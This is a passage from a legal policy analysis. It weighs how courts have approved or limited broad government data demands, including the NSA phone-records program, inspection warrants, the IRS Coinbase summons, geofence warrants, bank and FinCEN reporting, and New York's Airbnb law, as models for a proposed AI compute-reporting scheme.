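| 2013 | 423 | NSA |
| 2014 | 161 | the FISC, from February 5 |
| 2015 | 56 | the FISC, under the old program or its replacement |

emptywheel (2015) suggested that the fall from 423 to 161 might mean NSA searches for fewer numbers when it has to tell the court what they are, but added that more data would be needed to know. There are other possible reasons. The count for 2014 omits any numbers that NSA officials approved in January, and NSA could also use numbers that were already under a traditional FISA surveillance order without asking again. By 2014 the program was also public and politically toxic.

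Individual approval of searches was workable, since the court had to consider only three or four phone numbers a week. By comparison, the FBI now makes thousands of searches about Americans in Section 702 data each year. The figures for the telephone program do not show how closely the judges examined each request, because they include only the numbers approved, not those refused.

Compute reporting could use this arrangement only in part. No person ever looked at the vast majority of the call records, so a rule about searches protected most customers. An agency collecting compute reports would want to read each one as it arrived, because the aim is to notice large users whom nobody suspects. Court approval would make more sense for later steps, such as searching years of a company's past reports or tracing its business partners.

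### Was the program worth having?

NSA defended the program as fast and complete. Its analysts could trace a suspect's contacts across several phone companies at once. In the first three years under the court's orders, NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers.

When Walton reviewed the program in 2009, the government cited three preliminary FBI investigations that had begun with phone numbers the program reported. He did not think opening a preliminary investigation was particularly significant, and he ordered officials to explain how the program's value justified keeping so much information about Americans. By then the court had been renewing the program for nearly three years.

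The oversight board examined classified records and reached a harsher conclusion in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The program supplied extra leads about known suspects, but these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which let investigators focus elsewhere.

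The board recommended ending the program and deleting the records. One could defend keeping the archive on the grounds that seven years without a decisive case do not prove that it would never have mattered, and that preventing a single attack could do a great deal of good. The board's answer was that a program that does so much harm needs strong evidence that it works. A complete calling history can reveal intimate details of someone's life, and people who know the government has theirs may stop calling a journalist or an advocacy group. The board was not unanimous, and two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separate statements.

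In response, Obama announced a plan to end the program in its existing form but keep the ability to trace contacts without the government holding everyone's records. The collection continued in the meantime. A year later, Common Dreams (2015) reported that the board still listed its main recommendation as not implemented, although the administration had proposed legislation.

### Two courts disagree about the statute

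The board found the program unlawful, and its reasons included all the difficulties that the 2006 memorandum had left out. It added that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when NSA collected them, and that the government's reading of "relevant" was circular and unlimited in scope. The government had argued since 2006 that the statute did not expressly limit its demands to strictly relevant records, and that judges should defer to the executive branch's assessment of national security threats. Two FISC judges accepted the government's case in written opinions in 2013.

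The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had challenged the program in an ordinary federal court in New York, where both sides could argue. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal on May 7, 2015, when the Second Circuit held that the program exceeded what Congress had authorized, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). In the ruling's central passage, which the law firm Steptoe quotes, the government admitted that a vast amount of the data was not directly relevant to anything, but argued that all of it counted as relevant because the NSA might find something in it at some unknown time in the future. The judges rejected that meaning of "relevant".

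The Second Circuit did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and it left the trial court to reconsider whether to halt the program. Judge Sack, in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, wrote separately that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a new law, subject to a later constitutional challenge. The FISC had relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court case, to hold that the Fourth Amendment does not protect these records. The board doubted that a case from that era could settle the question for a program this broad and long-running.

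Congress instead ended the program with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2, 2015, which banned bulk collection under Section 215. The government now had to base each demand on a "specific selection term," such as a particular person, account or device. To get call records on a continuing basis, it had to show the FISC that it had reasonable suspicion about the term. The phone companies then supplied the connected records, out to two hops. A judge therefore decided before the government obtained the data, as with a warrant.

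The Act gave NSA 180 days to make the change. The U.S. government's *Memorandum of Law* (2015) asked the FISC to allow bulk collection during that period despite the Second Circuit's ruling, and Judge Michael Mosman agreed on June 29. He accepted that Congress wanted to end bulk collection but concluded that it had permitted the practice for six more months. He also wrote that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind the FISC and that he disagreed with that court's analysis, as Next TV's *FISA Court Renews Bulk Collection, for Now* reported. In October the Second Circuit refused to stop the program early because it too thought Congress had authorized the transition. *Second Circuit allows continuation of bulk collection for 180-day period*, by the blogger Dissent (2015), quotes that decision.

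### What about three dozen approvals established

The FISC approved the program every 90 days, or about 36 times by the time the Second Circuit ruled. Those approvals compelled the phone companies to cooperate, and the oversight board saw no evidence that any company had relied on them in bad faith. They also turned NSA's promises about searches into court orders, which is why Walton could restrict NSA's access to the database in 2009.

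The court's approvals did not establish that the statute allowed the program, because they were not thirty-six independent judgments. For seven years, nobody argued against the program and no judge answered the main legal question in writing, so each renewal could rest on the one before. Walton openly cited the court's earlier rulings as a reason to let collection continue.

The FISC adopted its interpretation in secret after hearing only the government's side, and the first appeals court to hear both sides rejected it. That doesn't prove the FISC was wrong. Mosman heard from outside lawyers in 2015 and still thought the program lawful, and the Supreme Court never resolved the conflict.

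The board rejected some defenders' argument that Congress had accepted the FISC's interpretation by twice extending Section 215 without changing it, partly because the public could not have known what the law was supposed to mean. In early 2006, while Congress was publicly debating how far Section 215 should reach, government lawyers were preparing to use it to collect everyone's call records, and nobody mentioned this in the public debate. A legislature that wants every cloud provider to report its large customers should therefore write that duty into the statute rather than rely on repeated court approval.

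## Court approval for a whole class: inspection warrants and tax summonses

American judges also approve demands that are broader than an ordinary warrant, which covers one suspect, but narrower than the phone-records orders, which covered nearly everyone with a phone. A city can get a warrant to inspect a home because nobody has inspected it for years, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can get records about everyone who made a certain kind of transaction. In these cases the judge approves a rule for selecting people, and the government doesn't need evidence against any particular person.

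### Housing inspections without a suspect

In November 1963, the manager of a San Francisco apartment building told a housing inspector on a routine annual visit that the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in the back of his unit. The building's permit did not allow that. Camara refused three times that month to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him for refusing.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the city's argument that warrants served no purpose for such visits. The city said that officials choose a whole area to inspect because of its age and condition, so a judge would have to either second-guess that policy or approve every request automatically. Without a warrant, Camara could not tell whether the city's program required an inspection of his home, how far the inspector could go, or whether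 the inspector had proper authority. A judge could check all of this without reconsidering the decision to inspect the area.

Camara also wanted the city to show probable cause to believe that his own home violated the housing code. The Court refused because area inspections could not work under that requirement. An inspector can't see faulty wiring from the street, and the occupant may not know about it. The Court held that probable cause exists if a home meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for inspection. Those standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

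The justices did not extend this reasoning to the police. Officers looking for stolen goods need probable cause to believe the goods are in a particular home, and can't search an entire city in the hope of finding them. The two cases differ because a housing department wants every building to be safe, so every inspection serves its purpose, whereas the police have no interest in homes without stolen goods. A compute-reporting scheme is more like the housing program, since the agency wants to know about every large user.

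The Court's other reasons give less support to compute reporting. Cities had inspected homes for generations with little public objection, and the inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. Compute reporting has no such history, and it would look less like an inspection if prosecutors could freely use the reports.

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant rule for inspections to business premises, in this case a locked warehouse. The Court also explained that an agency can subpoena a company's records without asking a judge first, as long as the demand is limited, relevant and specific, and the company can have a court review it before paying any penalty. A requirement to report compute resembles a demand for records more than a warehouse inspection, so it might need less advance approval than an inspection of the data center itself.

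### What the judge checks

In September 1975 an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the inspector explained that the business had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant.

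In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that OSHA needed a warrant for its inspections. OSHA could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan that drew on neutral sources, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wanted to inspect. The Court noted that OSHA's application to the lower court had not described its program or given facts showing why Barlow's fell within it.

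Inspectors may not need a warrant in industries such as liquor and firearms, because anyone who enters those businesses knows about their long history of close supervision. Cloud computing has no comparable history.

After *Barlow's*, a judge has three things to check:

1. The plan has to serve the law's purpose and use neutral criteria.
2. The selection rule has to turn those criteria into a list of sites, without letting an inspector pick a business out of spite.
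3. The site in the application has to be one that the rule selects.

In 1983, for example, OSHA applied for a warrant to inspect a Mosher Steel plant in Birmingham, Alabama. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* explains how the agency chose the plant. OSHA's plan concentrated on industries with injury rates above the average for private business. For each state, the agency ranked those industries, obtained a list of the companies in them from a marketing firm, and removed companies it had fully inspected in the previous fiscal year. Mosher's industry, fabricated structural metal, ranked 28th of the 250 most hazardous in Alabama. The plant was number 128 of 459 on the local list and had not been fully inspected since 1976.

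This is much more than a statement that the inspection is part of a program. The local office still had some discretion, because it could visit businesses in any order that used its resources efficiently. The office said it had picked Mosher because it was the next nearby business on the list.

Mosher wanted to question the OSHA supervisor who had scheduled the inspection and to see documents about how the plan worked. In 1986, a federal appeals court refused to allow either. It held that a court reviewing a warrant should look only at what the judge who issued it had seen, unless the employer can show deliberate or reckless falsehoods in the application. Judge Tuttle dissented, arguing that reading a plan may not reveal whether officials developed and ran it neutrally.

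Tuttle's worry seems well founded given that the FISA court for years approved NSA descriptions that didn't match how the software worked. But the majority also had a point that if every employer could demand documents and testimony about the whole plan, a routine inspection could turn into a long lawsuit. A compute-reporting law could avoid this by letting companies challenge the threshold and the selection rule in a single case before the first reports are due.

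Some judges reject weak applications. In 1985 Virginia's Supreme Court found a state application for another Mosher plant insufficient. The court expected officials, under state law, to explain how they had defined a hazardous industry, compiled the list and selected the employer, and to give the employer's inspection history.

### Tax records of people the IRS cannot name

The IRS normally uses a summons to seek information about a taxpayer it can name. It uses a "John Doe" summons to seek records from a bank or other company about people it cannot yet identify. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1975, and Congress responded the next year by requiring a court proceeding first, according to Justia.

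Under the U.S. Code, the IRS has to establish three things before it can serve the summons:

- The investigation concerns a particular person or an "ascertainable group or class of persons."
- There is a reasonable basis for believing that the person or group may have failed, or may fail, to comply with tax law.
- The information, including the people's identities, is not readily available from other sources.

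In 2019, Congress also barred the IRS from issuing the summons unless the request is narrowly tailored to information about the suspected failure to comply. The statute does not list this as a fourth finding the court must make, but a judge could presumably refuse a summons that violates it.

The judge hears only from the government and decides solely on its papers. The government also needs little suspicion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Ex Parte Petition* (2016) quotes a congressional report under which the government need only point to a type of transaction that suggests the possibility that someone did not report the correct tax. One appeals court thought the test was meant to stop the IRS from using summonses in an "arbitrary or quixotic" way.

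### The Coinbase summons

The Justice Department wrote that memorandum to get a summons for Coinbase, the largest American bitcoin-to-dollar exchange. The IRS wanted records of Americans who had made any transaction in convertible virtual currency from 2013 through 2015. Its agent had interviewed three taxpayers who had used virtual currency to evade tax. Two were companies that had Coinbase accounts and had disguised their bitcoin dealings as technology expenses. The memorandum also cited several people convicted in other cases, the relative anonymity of bitcoin, and the lack of routine reporting of bitcoin transactions to the IRS.

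Coinbase had served 3.2 million customers by then. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco approved the summons based on the government's written filings. Coinbase refused to comply, so the government had to return to the same judge and argue against the company.

The IRS and Coinbase also spent several months of 2017 trying to reach a settlement. They failed, but the IRS learned that most customers made only a few small transactions. It then narrowed its demand to accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 worth of bitcoin in a single year. The $20,000 had to come from one type of transaction, so an account with $12,000 of purchases and $12,000 of sales would not qualify. The IRS also left out customers who had only bought and held bitcoin, and those for whom Coinbase had already filed a certain tax form.

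The court's final order narrowed the IRS's summons to Coinbase again (Tax Notes, *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase*, 2017). Roberts (2017) reported in Fortune that the original summons covered more than a million accounts.

| | First summons, 2016 | Narrowed summons, 2017 | Court order, November 28, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | more than a million | 14,355 | 14,355 |
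| Transactions | all from 2013 through 2015 | about 8.9 million | about 8.9 million |
| Records | nine categories, including complete user profiles | six categories | basic identity, transaction history and account statements |

Corley let the IRS have each customer's name, address, birth date and taxpayer number, along with their transactions and statements. She struck out these records:

- account-opening records and copies of passports and driver's licenses
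- wallet addresses and public keys, which identify a user's bitcoin holdings
- Coinbase's background checks on its customers
- agreements that let someone else control an account
- instructions to send or receive bitcoin, and contact details for the other customers involved
- correspondence with customers

Corley reasoned that the IRS first had to find out whether a customer had a taxable gain. If there was none, the customer's letters to Coinbase were irrelevant, and the IRS needed a passport only if it doubted who the customer was. The government said it wanted everything at once so that it would not have to come back to court. Corley was unpersuaded, because the IRS could later ask for more about a particular customer, either from the customer or from Coinbase with notice to that customer.

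The same approach would suit compute reporting. An agency could collect the identity of every customer above the threshold and the amount of compute each used, but it would have to make a separate request, with notice, before asking what a particular customer was computing.

The order was still intrusive. It covered an average of about 620 transactions per account and included the names of the other parties to them.

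### How suspicion of a group can be strong or weak

Coinbase argued that the summons was too broad because the IRS had no sign of wrongdoing for each account. Corley answered that an IRS summons requires neither probable cause nor reasonable suspicion. The agency needed only a legitimate purpose and records relevant to it.

By the time of the order, the government also had better evidence about the group. Only 800 to 900 people a year had electronically reported a gain or loss that appeared to involve bitcoin. If nobody did so in more than one of the three years, all of them belonged to the narrowed group, and bitcoin traders filed on paper as often as everyone else, then only about 3,300 of the 14,355 customers reported such a gain or loss. More than three-quarters would have reported nothing recognizable as bitcoin. Some of these may have had no gain to report, or described it differently,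 but this is still much stronger evidence about a typical member of the group than three interviews are about a million people.

A judge can therefore ask how likely a typical member of the class is to have broken the law. A class can be ascertainable even if almost all its members have done nothing wrong.

This test would be awkward for compute reporting, because using a lot of computing power isn't illegal. Coinbase cited a 1974 case in which an appeals court refused to enforce a summons to Humble Oil. The IRS had wanted the company's records for general research into compliance and had no particular reason to suspect the people in them. Corley distinguished that case because the IRS was investigating an actual gap in reporting when it summoned Coinbase's records. An agency that only wanted to know who the large computing users were would look more like the IRS in *Humble Oil*.

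Once the law required reports, something like a John Doe summons could help enforce the reporting scheme, although it would be a poor way to create one. For example, if chip sales suggested that 30 companies had crossed the threshold but only 10 had reported, the agency could point to a reporting gap.

### Is the approval a formality?

Justice Tom Clark, who dissented in both *Camara* and *See*, predicted that cities would print "boxcar warrants" in pads of a thousand or more, with a blank for the street number. Justice John Paul Stevens similarly argued in *Barlow's* that the warrant was "essentially a formality," because the judge would ask only whether an inspection departed from senior officials' schedule. In his view, the warrant would not protect an innocent employer from the search itself.

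The tax orders lend this some support. Two of the earlier approvals that the government attached to its Coinbase memorandum, from 2011 and 2013, repeat the statutory tests almost word for word without discussing the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Order Granting Ex Parte Petition* contained ready-made findings for Corley in the same style. A judge may read the evidence carefully before signing a standard form, but nobody else can tell from the form whether the judge did.

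For inspections, the majority reasonably answered that officials will find it harder to harass a particular owner if they have to write down their selection rule and show how a business fits it. Stevens thought OSHA's internal rules already gave owners this protection, but an owner has more reason to trust a check by someone outside the agency. Court approval protects against favoritism and spite, but it does little about a rule that is too broad for everyone.

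Another problem is that Coinbase's customers could not oppose the summons when Corley first approved it. One of them, known as John Doe 4, later got permission to join the case and argued that the IRS was harassing bitcoin users, but Corley found no specific evidence of this. Another customer, James Harper, sued after the IRS had obtained his records. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Harper v. Rettig* (2023), he wanted the agency to destroy or return the records and asked the court to hold the John Doe statute unconstitutional. In its *Reply Brief* (2024), the New Civil Liberties Alliance argued on his behalf that the IRS had neither identified an ascertainable group nor shown that its members had failed to pay tax. Harper lost in the trial court and on appeal.

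Defenders of the procedure can reply that the company holding the records can object, and that Coinbase's objections greatly narrowed the summons. The IRS itself made the larger cut, reducing the number of accounts by more than 98% after learning from Coinbase what they looked like. The judge then removed several kinds of records. The agent told the court that the IRS would not have narrowed its demand if customers had been as active as it expected. A judge who saw only the government's papers could not have known that customers were less active than that.

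Some critics also wanted something less than a warrant for each customer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the Coinbase summons but conceded that a well-crafted summons could identify people under "genuine suspicion" of not paying tax, according to Dechert's *U.S. v. Coinbase* (2017).

Still, customers depend on the company being willing to fight. Coinbase refused to comply and litigated for months. Other companies might prefer to hand over the data and stay on good terms with the government. During the first seven years of the phone-records program, nobody argued the other side in court. Clark's dissent reports that in Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, about one in six. It also reports that San Francisco, where the law required people to let inspectors in, had fewer than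 ten refusals in a year.

Large AI developers could afford to object for themselves, if the law made sure they knew about the demand.

### Geofence warrants: everyone near a crime scene

A geofence warrant makes a technology company search its records for every phone that was near a certain place at a certain time. Macdonald (2026) observes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that this reverses the logic of most investigations. The police have a crime but no suspect, and start with everyone who was nearby.

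On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security cameras indicated that he had been talking on a phone, but the police learned little else. In June they asked a magistrate for a warrant to Google. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Google would supply anonymous location data for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. A circle of that size covers about 17 acres.
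2. Officers would shorten the list, and Google would show where the remaining phones had been over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. Officers would shorten it again and receive the names and phone numbers of the users who were left.

Google identified three people. One of them, Okello Chatrie, had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighborhood immediately afterward. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A panel of appeals judges then decided that the police had not conducted a search. The full appeals court split evenly on that question and let the result stand.

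On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the location data from Google was a search. Google's records showed a phone's position to within about 20 meters, roughly every two minutes. The government argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google keep the records. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. She wrote that people do not forfeit their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

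The Court did not say whether this warrant was valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left the lower courts to decide whether it met the requirements of probable cause and particularity (an exact description of what the police may search and seize). The ruling therefore neither bans nor approves geofence warrants. It also may not extend to compute reports, which reveal much less than a map of someone's movements.

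The people in a geofence have much less in common than the people in the other two classes. A home on a housing department's list is due for an inspection, and a Coinbase customer in the narrowed group had made the kind of transaction that people were apparently failing to report. Someone inside the Midlothian circle may just have been at the church next door. The police also decided which phones to pursue at the second and third steps, whereas Corley made the IRS start again with a named customer if it wanted more records.

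Both sides in the appeals court can cite *Camara*. Chatrie can point to the passage about stolen goods, because the police searched the data of everyone nearby hoping to find one man. The government can answer that its search covered 17 acres and one hour, not a whole city, and that it had good reason to think the robber's phone was in that area.

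## Compulsory reports without a judge: bank reporting and New York's rental law

American banks have reported large cash transactions to the Treasury since the 1940s, and no judge approves either the individual reports or the program as a whole. A compute-reporting law could work the same way. Requiring a judge to approve the whole compute-reporting program could add protection or reduce it, depending on what the law would require without that approval.

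The Fourth Amendment treats the customer who appears in a report differently from the company that has to file it.

### What the customer can object to

Under the third-party doctrine, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) takes that wording from *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case that the FISA court relied on for the phone-records program. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court had applied the same idea to bank records, holding that the government could get them from the bank without a warrant because the customer had no protected interest in them.

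In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the doctrine by holding that the government conducts a search when it gets as little as seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier. According to the law firm Wiley's *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), the Court reasoned that such records are revealing and that phones have a "pervasive and insistent" role in modern life. The geofence ruling in *Chatrie* extended the holding to a couple of hours of location data.

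A cloud customer's total usage looks more like a bank record than like location data, and the customer is usually a company. An AI developer without its own chips could argue that it has no real choice but to rent them, and a similar lack of choice was part of the reasoning in *Carpenter*. That argument would probably fail if the report covered only identity, quantity and dates, but it would be stronger if the provider also had to report what the customer was computing.

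### What the company can object to

The company that files the reports has a better claim, because the records are its own property. The leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which Judge Paul Engelmayer describes at length in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, length of stay and car, and to keep the records for 90 days. Police could inspect the records on demand and arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing.

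The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule. It held, as it had in *See v. City of Seattle*, that a business must be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty, a step called precompliance review. The Court added that review is needed only in the rare cases where a hotel objects, and that the city could meet this requirement by issuing an administrative subpoena.

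*Patel* therefore gives a company the right to go to a judge, but it doesn't require the agency to go to one first. If every cloud provider complied without objecting, no judge would ever review the scheme.

When a company does object, courts apply a lenient test. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made twenty companies and a trade association file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. An agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court said that agencies may check whether companies are behaving lawfully even if their only reason is "official curiosity." A compute-reporting statute that stated its purpose and listed the facts to be reported should pass this test fairly easily, at least if it covered only very large users.

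### Why the Supreme Court upheld bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require reports of almost any domestic payment, but in 1972 the department required them only for cash transactions over $10,000. The bank had to give the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number, describe the transaction, and say whom the customer was acting for.

Banks, depositors and the ACLU sued. A three-judge trial court held that the domestic reporting provisions violated the Fourth Amendment because the Treasury could have used them to demand the details of nearly every transaction. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. It considered only the reports that the Treasury had actually required and gave three main reasons for upholding them:

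- A bank takes part in the transaction and earns money from it, so it is not a bystander whom the government has recruited to watch someone else.
- The bank already has most of the information or would collect it for its own purposes.
- The rule covered "abnormally large" cash transactions, and Congress had grounds to think that criminals used transactions of that type.

The first two reasons apply well to cloud providers, because a provider sells the computing and already has the billing records. They apply less well to a report of the customer's purpose. The Court let the Treasury make banks ask customers for some facts the banks would not otherwise have wanted, but stressed that the extra information was limited and well described.

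The Court did not decide whether the reports violated the customers' rights. None of the depositors who sued claimed to have made a cash transaction over $10,000, so they had no standing to challenge the rule, and the banks could not raise the claim for them. Because the depositors lacked standing, the Court also left open whether customers must be told about a report, though it noted that banks were free to tell them. A compute-reporting law could settle this in advance by requiring providers to notify customers.

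Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned in a separate opinion, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, that a "significant extension" of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions for him. Payments can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He was especially worried that officials could see the reports without going through a court, which left the executive branch to balance public and private interests. Without Powell and Blackmun, only four justices would have supported the reporting rule.

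Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented, thought the Court had already gone too far. He observed that reports from every bookstore, hardware store and drugstore would also be highly useful to the government. The majority's limit was the size of the transaction. The government later cited usefulness again to justify collecting everyone's call records.

Inflation has weakened that limit. The threshold is still $10,000, but prices have risen several times over since 1972, so transactions that were abnormally large then may be fairly ordinary now. A fixed compute threshold would also cover more training runs as AI training grows.

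Access to the reports has widened too. In 1974, the head of any other federal agency had to ask the Treasury in writing for particular information and explain which investigation it was for. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) now keeps the reports in a searchable database that it opens to local, state, federal and foreign law enforcement, according to Judge Lucy Koh in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026).

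### What happened when the threshold fell to $200

In March 2025 FinCEN issued an order that tested Powell's warning. It required money services businesses, which cash checks and send money transfers, to report cash transactions between $200 and $10,000. The order covered 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border in California and Texas, where more than a million people lived. FinCEN relied on a 1988 law that lets the Treasury impose extra reporting in a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time.

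FinCEN wanted to find money that drug cartels were laundering. It chose a $200 threshold to catch nearly every transaction that a cartel might have split up to avoid the $10,000 rule, while leaving out trivial amounts.

Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego, had never handled a cash transaction over $10,000 and so had never filed a report. The new rule covered at least 99% of its business. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, expected 14 to 17 extra hours of paperwork a day in a shop that usually had one person on duty. Her own figures imply even more, since at least 2,200 transactions at 25 minutes per report comes to more than 900 hours a month. While the order was in force, she lost about half or more of the customers she explained it to. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals, and a similar business outside the covered area was a five-minute drive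 away.

Fred Biery, a federal judge in San Antonio, blocked the order for a group of Texas businesses in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives several reasons why the $200 rule probably violated the Fourth Amendment, although *Shultz* had upheld the $10,000 rule. The $10,000 rule covered abnormally large transactions and applied uniformly across the country. The $200 rule covered nearly all transactions, imposed an immense burden, and singled out certain businesses while exempting their competitors, including banks.

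The government replied that under *Miller* the customers had no protected privacy. Biery answered that courts must read *Miller* together with *Carpenter*, and he refused to extend *Shultz* to everyday transactions. His reliance on *Carpenter* is the most debatable part of the ruling, because that case was about tracking people's movements, and a $300 cash transfer is still a record that the customer shares with a business. His argument about the businesses' own rights is stronger because *Shultz* relied on the size of the transactions.

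A second Texas judge adopted Biery's reasoning in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The government appealed Biery's ruling to the Fifth Circuit, which heard the case on November 3. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that the judges seemed inclined to keep the order blocked. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that FinCEN's choice of ZIP codes was "random." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* lists the case as ongoing.

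In California, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Novedades on July 13, 2026, and kept the order blocked in the San Diego area. It declined to decide the Fourth Amendment question because the businesses were likely to win under ordinary administrative law.

The 1988 law lets the Treasury act only by "order." Administrative law distinguishes an order, which settles the facts of a particular case, from a rule, which sets policy for a class of people. Koh explained that FinCEN had in effect made a rule, because it had named no businesses, relied on general facts about the border, and resolved no dispute with anyone in particular. Its research on each ZIP code covered places rather than the businesses that had to report. FinCEN should therefore have published a proposal and invited comments. It had also probably acted unlawfully by ignoring compliance costs. The government's only evidence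 that it had considered them was a heavily redacted draft memo dated "March XX," and its lawyer could not say whether anyone had relied on the memo.

The dissenting judge, Kenneth Lee, wanted the trial court to examine more closely whether the businesses faced irreparable harm.

This distinction between rules and orders is close to the one between programmatic and individualized approval, but no judge approves anything in advance. An agency that wants reports from a whole class must first explain itself to the public. In a compute-reporting scheme, cloud providers would respond with their own figures, so that process could expose a bad threshold more effectively than a secret court application. The process would not limit what officials did with the reports afterward.

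Koh also mentioned a 1991 order in Houston that shows how evidence about one company can justify a much lower threshold. The Treasury made a money-transfer company report every transaction over $100, half the amount in the border order, after an informant had uncovered evidence of wrongdoing there and the IRS had searched the company. Similarly, officials with specific evidence that a cloud provider was hiding large customers could ask it to report smaller ones too, without lowering the threshold for other providers.

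FinCEN has since scaled back the reporting requirement but not ended it. In September 2025 it raised the threshold to $1,000 but extended the covered area into Arizona, and in March 2026 it added parts of New Mexico. On September 2, 2026, it issued another $1,000 order that covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents Gomez Escobar. The new order could last until about the start of March 2027 before it needs renewal.

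The rulings suggest that a court will ask what share of a company's business a threshold covers. By that measure, a compute threshold that only a few customers exceed looks like the rule in *Shultz*. One that covered most university labs and start-ups would be closer to the border order, even if providers could automate the reports and so avoid most of the paperwork. The rulings do not establish a constitutional minimum somewhere between $200 and $10,000, because Biery's was preliminary and the Ninth Circuit did not reach the question.

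### New York's demand for every rental

New York State prohibits most apartment rentals of less than 30 days in buildings where three or more families live, unless a permanent resident stays in the home. To find hosts who broke this law, New York City passed Local Law 146 in 2018. It required Airbnb and similar companies to send the city a monthly report on every short-term rental, with no minimum threshold. The report had to include the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of days rented, and the payments. A company that left out a listing could owe a penalty of $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater.

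Judge Engelmayer blocked the law on January 3, 2019, a month before it was to take effect. Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) reported that the law could have halved Airbnb's bookings in the city. The city could fairly take the predicted drop as a sign of how many hosts were breaking the housing law, though some lawful hosts might also have left to keep their details private.

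The ruling protected the companies' privacy, not their hosts', as the Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, emphasized. Hosts depended on a right that belonged to Airbnb, much as Coinbase's customers had depended on Coinbase. The city argued that the data were about the hosts, who had already shared them. Engelmayer answered that the hotel records in *Patel* were also about guests. A rental company, like a cloud provider, has its own reasons to keep customer records confidential, because rivals could exploit them and customers expect discretion.

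In the law's favor, no official would enter the companies' offices, and it specified the data so precisely that officials had no discretion to harass one company by asking it for more. But Engelmayer found that the law probably failed for two reasons.

The first was its scale. Airbnb had handled more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016, and the law would have given officials something close to a copy of its local customer database every month, with no end date. The city had sent only 15 subpoenas in total to Airbnb and HomeAway, the other company that sued, each aimed at particular suspected violations. Engelmayer thought so few subpoenas hardly proved that they didn't work. He worried that the city's argument would also let it collect every patient record to look for billing fraud, or every credit-card payment in a restaurant to look for unpaid tax.

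The second was the lack of precompliance review. The city replied that the lawsuit was itself a review, since a judge was examining the law before it took effect. Engelmayer disagreed, because even if he upheld the law in general, a company might have a good objection to a particular month's demand, for instance if the company had far more records than suspected violations. The law gave the company no way to raise that objection before penalties began.

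Under programmatic approval, a judge reviews a compute-reporting scheme once. The judge can consider the threshold and the list of facts to report, but can't foresee every provider's circumstances. If Engelmayer is right, the scheme would still need a way for providers to contest particular demands.

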